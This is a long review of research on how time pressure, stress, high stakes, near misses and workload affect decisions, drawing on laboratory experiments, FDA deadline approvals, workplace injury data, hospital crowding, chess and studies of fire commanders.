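In a Munich experiment, 379 students made 24 choices between gambles without real time pressure and 24 with it. Under time pressure, they had 120 seconds for one batch of twelve choices and 80 seconds for the other, a fifth less than people in trial runs had typically taken. They could divide the time among the choices as they liked. At the end, the computer could draw any one choice for payment, and a student who had not answered it received its worst possible outcome. Ninety students ran out of time at least once. The figures below are the average expected payout per choice, with unanswered choices counted at their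 worst outcome.

| Group | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 students who ran out of time | −€1.08 | −€2.29 |
| 289 students who finished | −€1.21 | −€1.22 |
| All 379 | −€1.18 | −€1.47 |

A researcher who dropped the 90 would conclude that time pressure cost people one cent per choice, when it cost the whole group 29 cents. Much of that loss comes from the harsh penalty for not answering, but such penalties are common outside the laboratory too. The problem also arises outside gambling tasks. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that a well-known finding about time pressure and cooperation failed to replicate because the original studies had excluded about half their participants for missing the time limit.

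The students who ran out of time under pressure chose better than the others when there was no time pressure, and took longer over the 24 choices (324 seconds against 221). Even under time pressure they did better on the early choices. But they spent too long on those, and only 19 of the 90 answered the last one, although the freedom to divide one's time should in theory improve decisions.

If this holds in organisations, which is far from certain, a company that promotes people for meeting deadlines may be passing over some of its most careful decision-makers. The students who scored well on reasoning tests and were confident in their abilities were less likely to miss the time limit, so care and speed can go together, though much of the difference between people remained unexplained.

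### Stress without a clock

Pressure can make decisions worse even when there is plenty of time. In 1987 Giora Keinan had 101 students solve decision problems on a computer with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. It made no difference whether they believed they could control the shocks. How thoroughly students went through the options was related to whether they answered correctly.

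This result partly conflicts with Janis and Mann's theory, which attributes such haste to a lack of time, because Keinan's students had all the time they wanted and still stopped early. One possible reason is that stress reduces people's ability to consider several options at once. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, concludes that acute stress impairs working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or ideas).

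Stress has a small average effect on decisions. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand's 2016 meta-analysis of 32 datasets, with 1,829 participants, compared people who had gone through a stressful procedure with people who had not. Stress made choices riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous, with a standardised difference of 0.17. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen calm one about 55% of the time. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad idea and practically zero in the rest.

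Researchers disagree even on whether stress makes people take more risks or fewer. In a more recent brain-imaging experiment, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose between a sure win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning. After stress they chose the gamble less often, contrary to Starcke and Brand's finding. The researchers suggest that the sure win took less effort to evaluate, so people may have been avoiding effort rather than risk. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reviews the evidence on sex differences, which is also mixed. Some experimenters found that stress made men bolder and women more careful, others that it made men more careful, and others found no difference between the sexes.

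The effects of fear are a bit more consistent. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 effects from 9,544 people and found that fear goes with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk. The correlation was 0.22, so fear accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Many of the studies measured how fearful people already were instead of frightening them, so some of the correlation may reflect personality.

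Fear goes with caution, while stress, on average, goes with slightly more risk-taking. This may be because someone who fears an explosion is afraid of a possible outcome of their decision, whereas the stress in experiments is unrelated to the decision. Participants are embarrassed by a panel or put a hand in freezing water, then choose whether to take a gamble that has nothing to do with either. In a launch review, people may fear both an explosion and the meeting with their boss, and they may fear the meeting more.

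### Does stress make people impatient?

A person who values quick rewards too highly might launch today to avoid a week's delay. Psychologists measure this as delay discounting, which is how fast a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. The usual formula is SV = A / (1 + kD), where SV is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Someone with a k of 1 per month would value €20 now and €40 in a month equally.

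Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 14 effects from 11 studies that put people under stress and compared them with a control group. Stress had no statistically significant effect on how impatient people were for money. The average standardised difference was −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and whether the money was real made no detectable difference. A 2014 meta-analysis had reported that stress made people considerably more impatient, but it included studies that only asked people how stressful their lives were, and people with hard lives may have good reasons to want their money now.

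The title is slightly stronger than the results justify, because the interval includes a medium-sized effect as well as zero. The analysis does show that the older, larger estimate was not well founded.

An average effect near zero could also result from people reacting in opposite ways. In *Now or Later?*, Simon, Jiryis and Admon (2021) tested 150 women before and after a stressful procedure. Some became more impatient and others less, and both kinds of change were associated with stronger emotional and hormonal reactions. The usual small shifts in scores between two tests would not explain the link with hormones. Results may differ again in tasks where people have to discover the long-term payoffs for themselves. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) exposed men to ice water and made them sing, and afterwards the men chose the options with better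 long-term rewards less often.

### Better decisions after stress

*Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence* (Shields, Lam and colleagues, 2016) reports the result that fits worst with common sense. The experiment involved 119 students at the University of California, Davis. Half gave a recorded speech to a stern panel about their qualifications for the job they wanted, then did difficult arithmetic while the panel judged them. The rest read a scientific article aloud and did arithmetic undisturbed. After 15 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, everyone took a test of decision-making competence. It checks, for example, whether people answer a question consistently whether its wording emphasises benefits or drawbacks, and how well they can judge what they know.

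The stressed group scored higher, by a standardised difference of 0.41. The interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so the true effect could be close to zero. Students whose levels of the adrenal hormone DHEA rose more also scored higher, though this is only a correlation.

There is a second finding in the paper that matters more for safety. Stress also made the scores more spread out. On a scale where the calm group averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the stressed group averaged 106 with a standard deviation of almost 22. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the calm students and 17% of the stressed ones would fall below 85, so the higher average would not have reduced the number of poor performers at all. Below 70 there would be 2% of the calm students and 5% of the stressed. An organisation that cares mainly about its worst decisions could therefore lose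 from something that improves the average. (The spread may instead come from a few very high scorers, and 119 people are too few to say much about the extremes.)

*Exposure to acute stress* measured careful answers to a questionnaire. Police work needs quick reactions, and stress may not always hurt those either. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, police officers went through a stressful situation and then decided, in a computer simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more made fewer errors, especially with armed Black men, whom stereotypes cast as the most threatening. All the officers had gone through the stress, so the study can't show that they would have done worse without it. Their whole task was also to look for a threat, which differs from an engineer's search through test data for something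 unexpected.

Both of these experiments tested people after the stressful event was over. Forbes and colleagues included studies that tested people up to two hours afterwards, and excluded one in which people chose during the stress. In a control room, the decision is itself the stressful event, so people make it while under stress.

### Larger rewards

Raising the stakes did not improve performance in an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). The researchers worked in rural India, where they could afford to offer sums that really mattered to participants. They had 87 people play six games of memory, creativity and motor skill, with a top reward of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, depending on the group. The 400-rupee group did worst, even though someone in it who did very well at all six games could earn about half a year's average spending.

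A second experiment, with students at MIT, helps explain why. Raising the top reward from $30 to $300 made the students better at pressing two keys as fast as possible, which takes only effort, but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten. People seem to try harder when much is at stake, and on some tasks trying harder makes them perform worse.

Benjamin Enke and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), tested whether larger rewards reduce reasoning errors. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people usually get wrong, such as estimating a probability when it is easy to overlook how common something is to begin with. Some students got no reward for a right answer, some got a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. With the very high reward, students took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better or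 no better.

The two studies differ on whether large stakes do harm. Ariely's games relied on skills that nerves can disrupt, while Enke's students worked on problems where the hard part was noticing that the obvious answer was wrong, and more effort along the same lines doesn't help with that. Neither study supports the idea that people will reason well about a launch just because lives depend on it. Both are also limited because participants could win money but did not risk losing a job or causing a death.

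### Teams under pressure

James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston tested whether stress narrows team members' attention to their own part of the job in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999). Members of teams under stress were more likely to lose sight of the team and focus on their individual tasks, and teams where this happened performed worse. The researchers assigned the stress but only measured the loss of perspective, so it is less certain that this loss caused the poor performance. Performing badly may also weaken members' sense of being a team.

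Wim Kamphuis and colleagues (2011) created a more realistic danger than most experiments do by telling three-person teams working on a complex planning task that the oxygen level in the room might fall. Under this threat, leaders became more controlling and teams handled information more narrowly, as threat rigidity predicts. Unlike the carrier crews the Berkeley researchers studied, these teams had not practised handing over authority. With 27 teams split between two conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations. This problem is common in research on teams because each team counts as one observation, so 81 participants, a respectable sample for an experiment on individuals, gave only 27 observations.

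Laboratory tests of groupthink have had mixed results. In an early test, Matie Flowers (1977) gave student teams a crisis to discuss and varied how close-knit the team was and how its leader behaved. Teams whose leader invited all views proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other well made no difference, although Janis had put closeness at the centre of his theory. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) then varied closeness and threat together, and found that groups with both made the worst decisions. This partly answers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's suspicion that threat alone explained the poor decisions. In a further experiment, groups under threat decided better if they had an excuse for failing, in this case distracting music. They seem to have been partly protecting their reputation.

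Time pressure affects groups less uniformly than either theory suggests. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) arranged the information so that members of some groups initially leaned towards the better option and members of others towards the worse one. Time pressure could then improve or worsen the decision, depending on those first leanings and on what the group discussed. This is roughly what the accumulation model would predict, because people's starting point matters more when they take in less evidence. A team with sound instincts may lose little by holding a short meeting, but a team with bad instincts would also think its instincts were sound.

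### Judging a manager who got lucky

The experiments closest to a real launch decision examine what people learn from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to evaluate the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager, short of time, had skipped a review by outside colleagues and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Everyone read the same account of these decisions, but with one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, and the craft could still send its data only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

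Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Yet the lucky manager and the one who failed had made identical decisions and produced identical flaws, and their outcomes differed only because of the position of the sun. NASA staff made the same mistake as the students, which is important because few of the results here include anyone other than students.

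Unfair ratings of managers are not necessarily dangerous, so Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and decided whether to drive it when bad weather might wreck its wheels. They all received the same failure data and estimates of wheel damage, but one group also read about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

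It is usually unreasonable to feel safer after a near miss. Suppose a defect appears on either 20% or 60% of flights, and engineers consider the two rates equally likely. Whenever the defect appears, it has a 50% chance of destroying the craft. The risk of losing the next flight is then 20%. Now the defect appears, and by luck the craft survives. This is three times as likely if the defect rate is 60%, so the engineers should now consider the higher rate three times as likely as the lower one, and raise their estimate of the risk for the next flight to 25%. If they record only that the craft survived, they will instead lower it to about 19%.

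Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt the situation was less risky but had not necessarily lowered the probability of failure they would state. This is harder to correct than a miscalculated probability. If the finding is right, a review board could ask every engineer for a failure probability, get the same numbers as last year, and miss that all of them had become more willing to fly.

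Pilots make similar judgments about flying. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about colleagues who had taken off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments alone. The participants judged close calls much like flights that ended safely. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* covers a related experiment, with cases that included flying on minimum fuel and landing in freezing rain with no report on braking conditions. The outcome affected how pilots rated the decision, how risky they thought it was, and whether they said they would do the same. These were written scenarios, which are much less memorable than real flights, so pilots may learn more from close calls they experience themselves.

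How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to affect their later decisions. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, seeing it instead as a disaster that only luck prevented removes the false reassurance. However, it does little more than that, since people who heard about a lucky escape in those terms were about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss.

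This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to make organisations safer by circulating reports of near misses. It suggests that a badly written report can do harm, while a well-written one may make no difference. The shuttle programme shows why the wording matters. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* points out that earlier flights had lost foam and returned safely by luck, and that NASA had not recognised the foam loss as a near miss before it destroyed Columbia.

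### What a student in a laboratory cannot tell us

Most participants in these experiments were students in their early twenties, and they stood to gain little money. Kocher and colleagues paid about €17 on average for 75 minutes and told participants in advance that they couldn't leave with a net loss. Real launch directors might do better, since they have experience and were chosen for the job. But as Kocher and colleagues point out, people also choose jobs that suit them, and the students who kept to the deadline were not the ones who made the best decisions. NASA staff were no better than students at judging the lucky manager.

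In the gambling experiments, the person who took the risk also bore the loss. A launch director risks mostly other people's lives and partly his or her own career, and the choice that protects one can endanger the other. Experiments in which the risk-taker bears the whole loss can't show which the director would put first.

Experiments of this size also can't detect changes in rare errors. If pressure doubled the rate of a fatal misjudgement from one decision in 1,000 to one in 500, a researcher would need about 23,000 decisions with pressure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Olschewski and Rieskamp's first experiment had about 5,000 of each, which is a lot for a laboratory experiment. They could detect a rise in an error rate from 3% to 10% because the error was already fairly common.

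Half an hour in front of a stern panel may sharpen somebody's thinking, but Shields and colleagues expressly doubt that their result extends to chronic stress. A launch campaign with months of postponements is closer to chronic stress than to a short laboratory test.

The largest gap between these experiments and a real launch may be that participants could not negotiate the deadline. Kocher's students had 80 seconds for twelve decisions and could not ask for more time, and neither could Olschewski and Rieskamp's. For a launch team, the deadline is often worth disputing, because somebody can usually move it. The team's most important decision under time pressure may be whether to accept the deadline at all, and participants in these experiments did not have that choice.

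## What records of deadlines, workloads and accidents show

Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, drug regulators can miss a deadline, though doing so has consequences. Their records show when they approved each drug and what problems it later caused. These records cover real decisions by experienced people with a lot at stake, but nobody assigned the pressure at random.

Hurried decisions may turn out worse simply because they concern harder cases, a problem that researchers call case mix. Suppose 5% of easy drugs and 20% of difficult ones later need a serious warning, however carefully anyone reviews them. If easy drugs make up 80% of a regulator's unhurried approvals but only 20% of its hurried ones, the warning rate will be 8% for the unhurried approvals and 17% for the hurried ones, even though haste had no effect.

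### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency promised to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer something that existing treatments do not, and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. Missing these goals could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once a review was late, finishing it sooner no longer helped the agency meet its goal, so there was much less reason to hurry. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

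In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined this with data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first established that the deadline affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. If a priority drug was still under review, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. For other drugs the peak came in month twelve, and it moved to month ten when the deadline was shortened to ten months. Drugs submitted before 1992 had no such peaks, so it's hard to explain them by anything but the deadline.

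The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if the FDA withdrew 2% of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean it withdrew about 12% of those approved just before the deadline. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.3 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline. Withdrawals are rare, though, and given the standard errors, the true ratio for them could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 32.

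FDA officials disputed the 2008 result in the same journal within months. Two of them, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, later contributed to a fuller reply by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), titled *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which used the agency's internal database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of a review and later warnings or withdrawals. Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers might not have been able to foresee these problems from the data they had. The agency knows its own records best, but it has an interest in the result. Because only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, the margin of error on any odds ratio for withdrawals is at least a factor of three in either direction, so the reply can't rule out a substantial effect.

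A third study, by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) for a median of nearly twelve years, and its result fell between the other two. Drugs approved close to their deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. BMJ notes that only 52 drugs were approved within 60 days of their deadline. Nearly half of the events were safety communications, which are milder than a warning on the label. Together, the three studies make a doubling of the risk more believable than a sevenfold rise.

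The evidence counts against the difficulty of the drugs as the whole explanation for Carpenter's result. Difficult drugs probably do take longer to review, and in a study of drugs approved up to 2019, covered in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, those with reviews of more than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner than the rest. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs with the slowest reviews in Carpenter's study should also have had the most safety problems. Most of the standard drugs in the comparison group were approved after the deadline, because the FDA approved few well ahead of it, yet they had fewer problems than the drugs approved just before it.

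When the FDA turns a drug down before the deadline, the company may return with more data or a better label. The drugs approved late may therefore be safer because they got a second look, not because their reviewers felt calmer. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs on characteristics such as novelty and the company's experience, and the results mostly held, but they say that matching can't remove differences nobody recorded.

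They suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the agency settles the label and consults outside experts. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go before an expert committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have been even less likely to do so, but only one of two statistical models supports this.

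The FDA still works to these deadlines. It met its goals 96% of the time for the novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. It has also piloted a voucher scheme that promised selected drugs a review in one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of its office of new drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (as RAPS's *DIA* reported). *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers but none since its commissioner left in May 2026, though the health department maintains that the pilot continues. It will take years to learn whether the fast reviews did harm, because in Downing's data the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years.

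### Clearing the desk in December

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea over more than thirty years. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

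The researchers know of no agency in the sample that had a formal target for the calendar year, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. They think regulators want to finish pending work before a new period starts. Regulators usually do this by approving drugs, because approvals are visible output and the harm from a bad one takes years to appear.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Month-end approvals showed a similar pattern. With the strictest controls, the December result is just short of statistical significance in the American data but clearly significant in the European data. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports, as one would expect if the cause were workload rather than the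 month itself.

Cohen and colleagues did more than the deadline studies to test for case mix. December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review, so agencies don't appear to save their hardest cases for the end of the year. The result also held after adjusting for market size, which matters because a popular drug collects more reports simply by having more users. To test whether companies time their riskiest applications to fall due in December, hoping for a lax reviewer, the researchers worked out when the FDA would have decided on each American drug if it had kept to its schedule. Adverse effects were higher for drugs the agency actually approved in December, but not for drugs that were due then.

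That test makes manipulation by companies unlikely, but it doesn't explain why reviewers approved one application in December and held another until January. Nobody knows when agencies rejected drugs, so the records also can't show whether busy reviewers turned down good ones.

The paper's estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year is uncertain. The researchers started with 77 drugs approved each December and 1,200 reports per drug, then assumed that the rush added 20% more reports and that 7.6% of the extra reports were deaths caused by the drug. A report records somebody's suspicion, and many deaths go unreported, so the true number could be much lower or higher. The researchers couldn't measure how many patients the drugs helped, so they leave open whether faster approval does more good than harm overall. They point out that even if regulators are generally too strict,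 relaxing only at the end of December makes no sense. One of their suggestions is a "holding tank", in which regulators would look again in early January at drugs approved in the rush, before they go on sale.

### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Quarterly earnings forecasts also put pressure on managers. When eBay missed the forecast for the end of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to fall just short can delay spending, including spending on worker safety, or ask people to work harder.

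Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at American companies that had met or narrowly beaten analysts' forecasts with injuries at companies that had missed them or beaten them easily. The sample had 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts and one in 27 at the others, a difference of about five injuries a year in a plant with 1,000 workers. The gap was 5% to 15% after adjustment for other differences.

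Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that barely met them. This counts against the explanation that bad management causes both weak results and accidents, because the companies that missed would then have had the most injuries. The design can't exclude the possibility that a late surge in orders both rescued the quarter and exhausted the staff, in which case the forecast would have played no part. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending. This fits their explanation, but a surge in orders could also account for the heavier workloads.

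Debt creates a more lasting pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rise when companies carry more debt or lose cash, and fall when cash comes in unexpectedly. Financially weak companies might be unsafe for other reasons, and *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), an earlier draft, describes two ways of dealing with this. The first is to compare each workplace with itself in other years, so that plants that are always dangerous don't account for the result. But a bad new manager could still both lose the company's cash and make its workplaces less safe. The second method matters more because it addresses this problem, by looking at gains and losses of cash that plausibly had nothing to do with how well the company was managed. It works only if those gains and losses really did have outside causes.

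*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also found that safety for rank-and-file employees got worse after a company broke the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors power over it. But outside scrutiny can also help. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021), companies that more analysts followed had lower injury rates, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two findings about analysts needn't conflict, because a manager may take more care over safety when analysts are watching but still cut corners in a quarter when the company can only just meet a forecast.

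All these studies count injuries, which come from many small decisions about staffing, training and maintenance, so they provide little evidence about a single decision to launch or release something. They show rather well how production pressure uses up a safety margin before any emergency begins, much as Rasmussen described.

### Busy days and busy weeks in hospitals

*Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) used hospital records of patient transport and of heart and chest surgery to distinguish the effects of short and long rushes. When the load rose by 10%, surgical patients left hospital about two days sooner, but staff couldn't keep this up. Each 1% of overwork, meaning load that had stayed high for some time, added about six hours to a patient's stay, and a 10% rise in overwork was associated with a 2% rise in the likelihood of death. Staff who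 look efficient in the first week of a rush may therefore be slow and more dangerous by its end.

Another explanation is that sick patients make a ward busy, rather than a busy ward harming patients. Hospitals may also postpone easy operations when beds run short, which leaves the patients most likely to die. Adjusting for age and illness helps only as far as the records describe how ill people were. In a second study, published in 2012, Kc and Terwiesch reduced this problem by using how full a cardiac intensive care unit was on a particular day, which depends mostly on the other patients in it. When the unit was full, doctors moved patients out early, and those patients were more likely to have to come back.

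Early discharge still freed beds overall when patients were less severely ill, but for the sickest patients it used more capacity than it saved. For example, if discharging a patient one day early adds a 10% chance of a twelve-day return, it uses an average of 1.2 bed-days to save one, so hurrying difficult cases can lengthen a backlog.

The harm may also start suddenly. In *Stress on the Ward* (2015), Ludwig Kuntz, Roman Mennicken and Stefan Scholtes examined 82,280 patients with dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals and estimated that deaths rose once a department was more than 92.5% full. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding in their first week, and among them it accounted for one death in seven. The study was observational, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and bed occupancy has no direct equivalent for a release team. But if workload does harm mainly above some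 limit, an organisation that tracks only its average workload will miss the periods when that limit is exceeded.

### Why quick chess moves are often good ones

Researchers can judge the quality of decisions directly in chess, whereas with drugs, injuries and deaths they judge decisions by what happened afterwards. A computer that plays far better than any human can calculate how much worse a move was than the best one available, whoever won the game. The clock also records how long each move took.

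Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter did this for professional players in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*. They found that faster moves were better. The drift-diffusion model predicts this result when some positions are easier than others, even though it appears to contradict the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose half of all positions are easy, with a drift of 3, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.5. The first row below shows the decisions of a player with a threshold of 1, and the second shows those of a player who has had to lower the threshold to 0.5 because of time pressure.

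| | Easy positions | Hard positions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 | 0.33 units of time, 0.2% wrong | 0.92 units of time, 27% wrong |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.15 units of time, 4.7% wrong | 0.24 units of time, 38% wrong |

In both rows, the quick decisions are better because they come mostly from easy positions. But forcing the player to hurry raises the overall error rate from about 14% to 21%. A player who thinks for twenty minutes usually does so because no move looks clearly right, and would not have played better by moving after two minutes.

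To measure the effect of hurrying, researchers have to compare chess moves where something other than the position determined how much time was spent. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid chess, which allows far less time, than in games at normal speed. In *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, Steffen Künn, Juan Palacios and Nico Pestel measured the air at tournaments and found that pollution led to more errors, especially when players were short of time. Air quality doesn't affect how hard a position is, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. Experts who are tired or slightly unwell seem able to compensate when they have time to spare, but not when it runs out.

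Chess players get thousands of games of practice with clear results. Hardly anyone who approves rockets or medicines gets practice like that, so people in those jobs probably make worse errors under pressure than chess players do. Companies can also easily credit speed for good results that came from easy cases. A company may well find that its shortest release reviews ended best and conclude that it can shorten the rest. An AI developer that cut its testing time on such evidence would leave too little time to test its most difficult models.

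## What studies of people at work show

The record of an urgent decision may be enough to judge the choice, but it doesn't show what the person noticed or which other options came to mind. To learn that, researchers have to watch people at work or question them afterwards, so their results depend partly on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Fire commanders who said they made no decisions

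Klein's theory that experts act on their first workable idea came from interviews. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Each commander first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline. For each point where the commander could have acted differently, they asked what he had known and why he had chosen as he did.

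At 127 of the 156 decision points analysed (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works. He compared options at 18 (the study's discussion section gives 16) and had to invent a response at the other 11. About 78% of the choices took less than a minute. The commanders rarely felt that they had decided anything.

The percentages are slightly uncertain because of how the interviewers counted decisions. When a commander could think of no alternative, they asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, or suggested something themselves, and counted a decision if this produced two options. But even if a third of the 127 points shouldn't have counted, the share of decisions in which commanders compared options would rise only from 12% to 16%.

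A bigger worry is that someone who hesitated between two plans for ten seconds may later remember only the one he carried out, and thirteen of the incidents were more than a year old. Klein and colleagues tried to guard against this by looking for signs of deliberate comparison before considering any other explanation. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

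Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, relied less on memory. They fitted 23 British fire commanders with head-mounted cameras, filmed 33 incidents, and had each commander explain the footage within 24 hours. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from the first assessment to action, although British guidance assumed that commanders make a plan before acting.

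Commanders also skipped the planning stage when there was no hurry, for example when a storm had damaged a roof and the area below was already closed. Time pressure is therefore probably not the main reason they do it, although with only 9 to 13 incidents of each kind the study could have missed a moderate difference. More experienced commanders were no likelier to go straight to action, which is awkward for Klein's theory, since recognition should improve with experience. (Nearly all of them did it most of the time, so there was little variation to explain.)

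Neither study measured whether the decisions were good. One of Klein's commanders had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. In under a minute he considered and rejected a harness, a strap and a new way of using the strap, then settled on a belt that firefighters wear on ladders. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew who happened to be on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he should have used a rope.

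The incident in Klein's fieldwork most like a decision at a technology company was also the least typical. It was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, and the local crews had never fought anything like it. People compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in that fire, almost always in a group, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. The fieldwork therefore gives little support for letting an executive decide a release by instinct when there are two weeks to think about it.

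### When to trust a hunch

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they agreed on most of the important questions. They think a professional's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that observable signs are reliably connected to what happens next, and if the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions and could detect infections before blood tests did. People who predict share prices do not meet the first condition, because the market price already reflects any useful public information.

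Confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is reliable, because people can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill. A job title is not much better, because the same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another. The conditions have to be checked for each judgement separately.

A pilot who senses, just before touchdown, that the aircraft is sinking too fast meets both conditions. The physics is constant, and the pilot learns within seconds whether the judgement was right, thousands of times in a career. The same pilot may also judge that an approach flown much too fast will still end safely. The physics is just as regular, but the feedback is misleading because nearly all such landings do end safely. If one in 1,000 ended in an accident, a pilot who had made 30 of them would have a 97% chance of never having had an accident.

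A surgeon who senses that a vessel is about to bleed finds out at once whether the feeling was right. But when the surgeon judges whether a patient is strong enough for an operation, complications may appear weeks later under another doctor's care, and nobody learns how the patients who were turned away would have done. Statistical formulas are often more accurate than experts at judgements of this kind. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them and the expert in 8.

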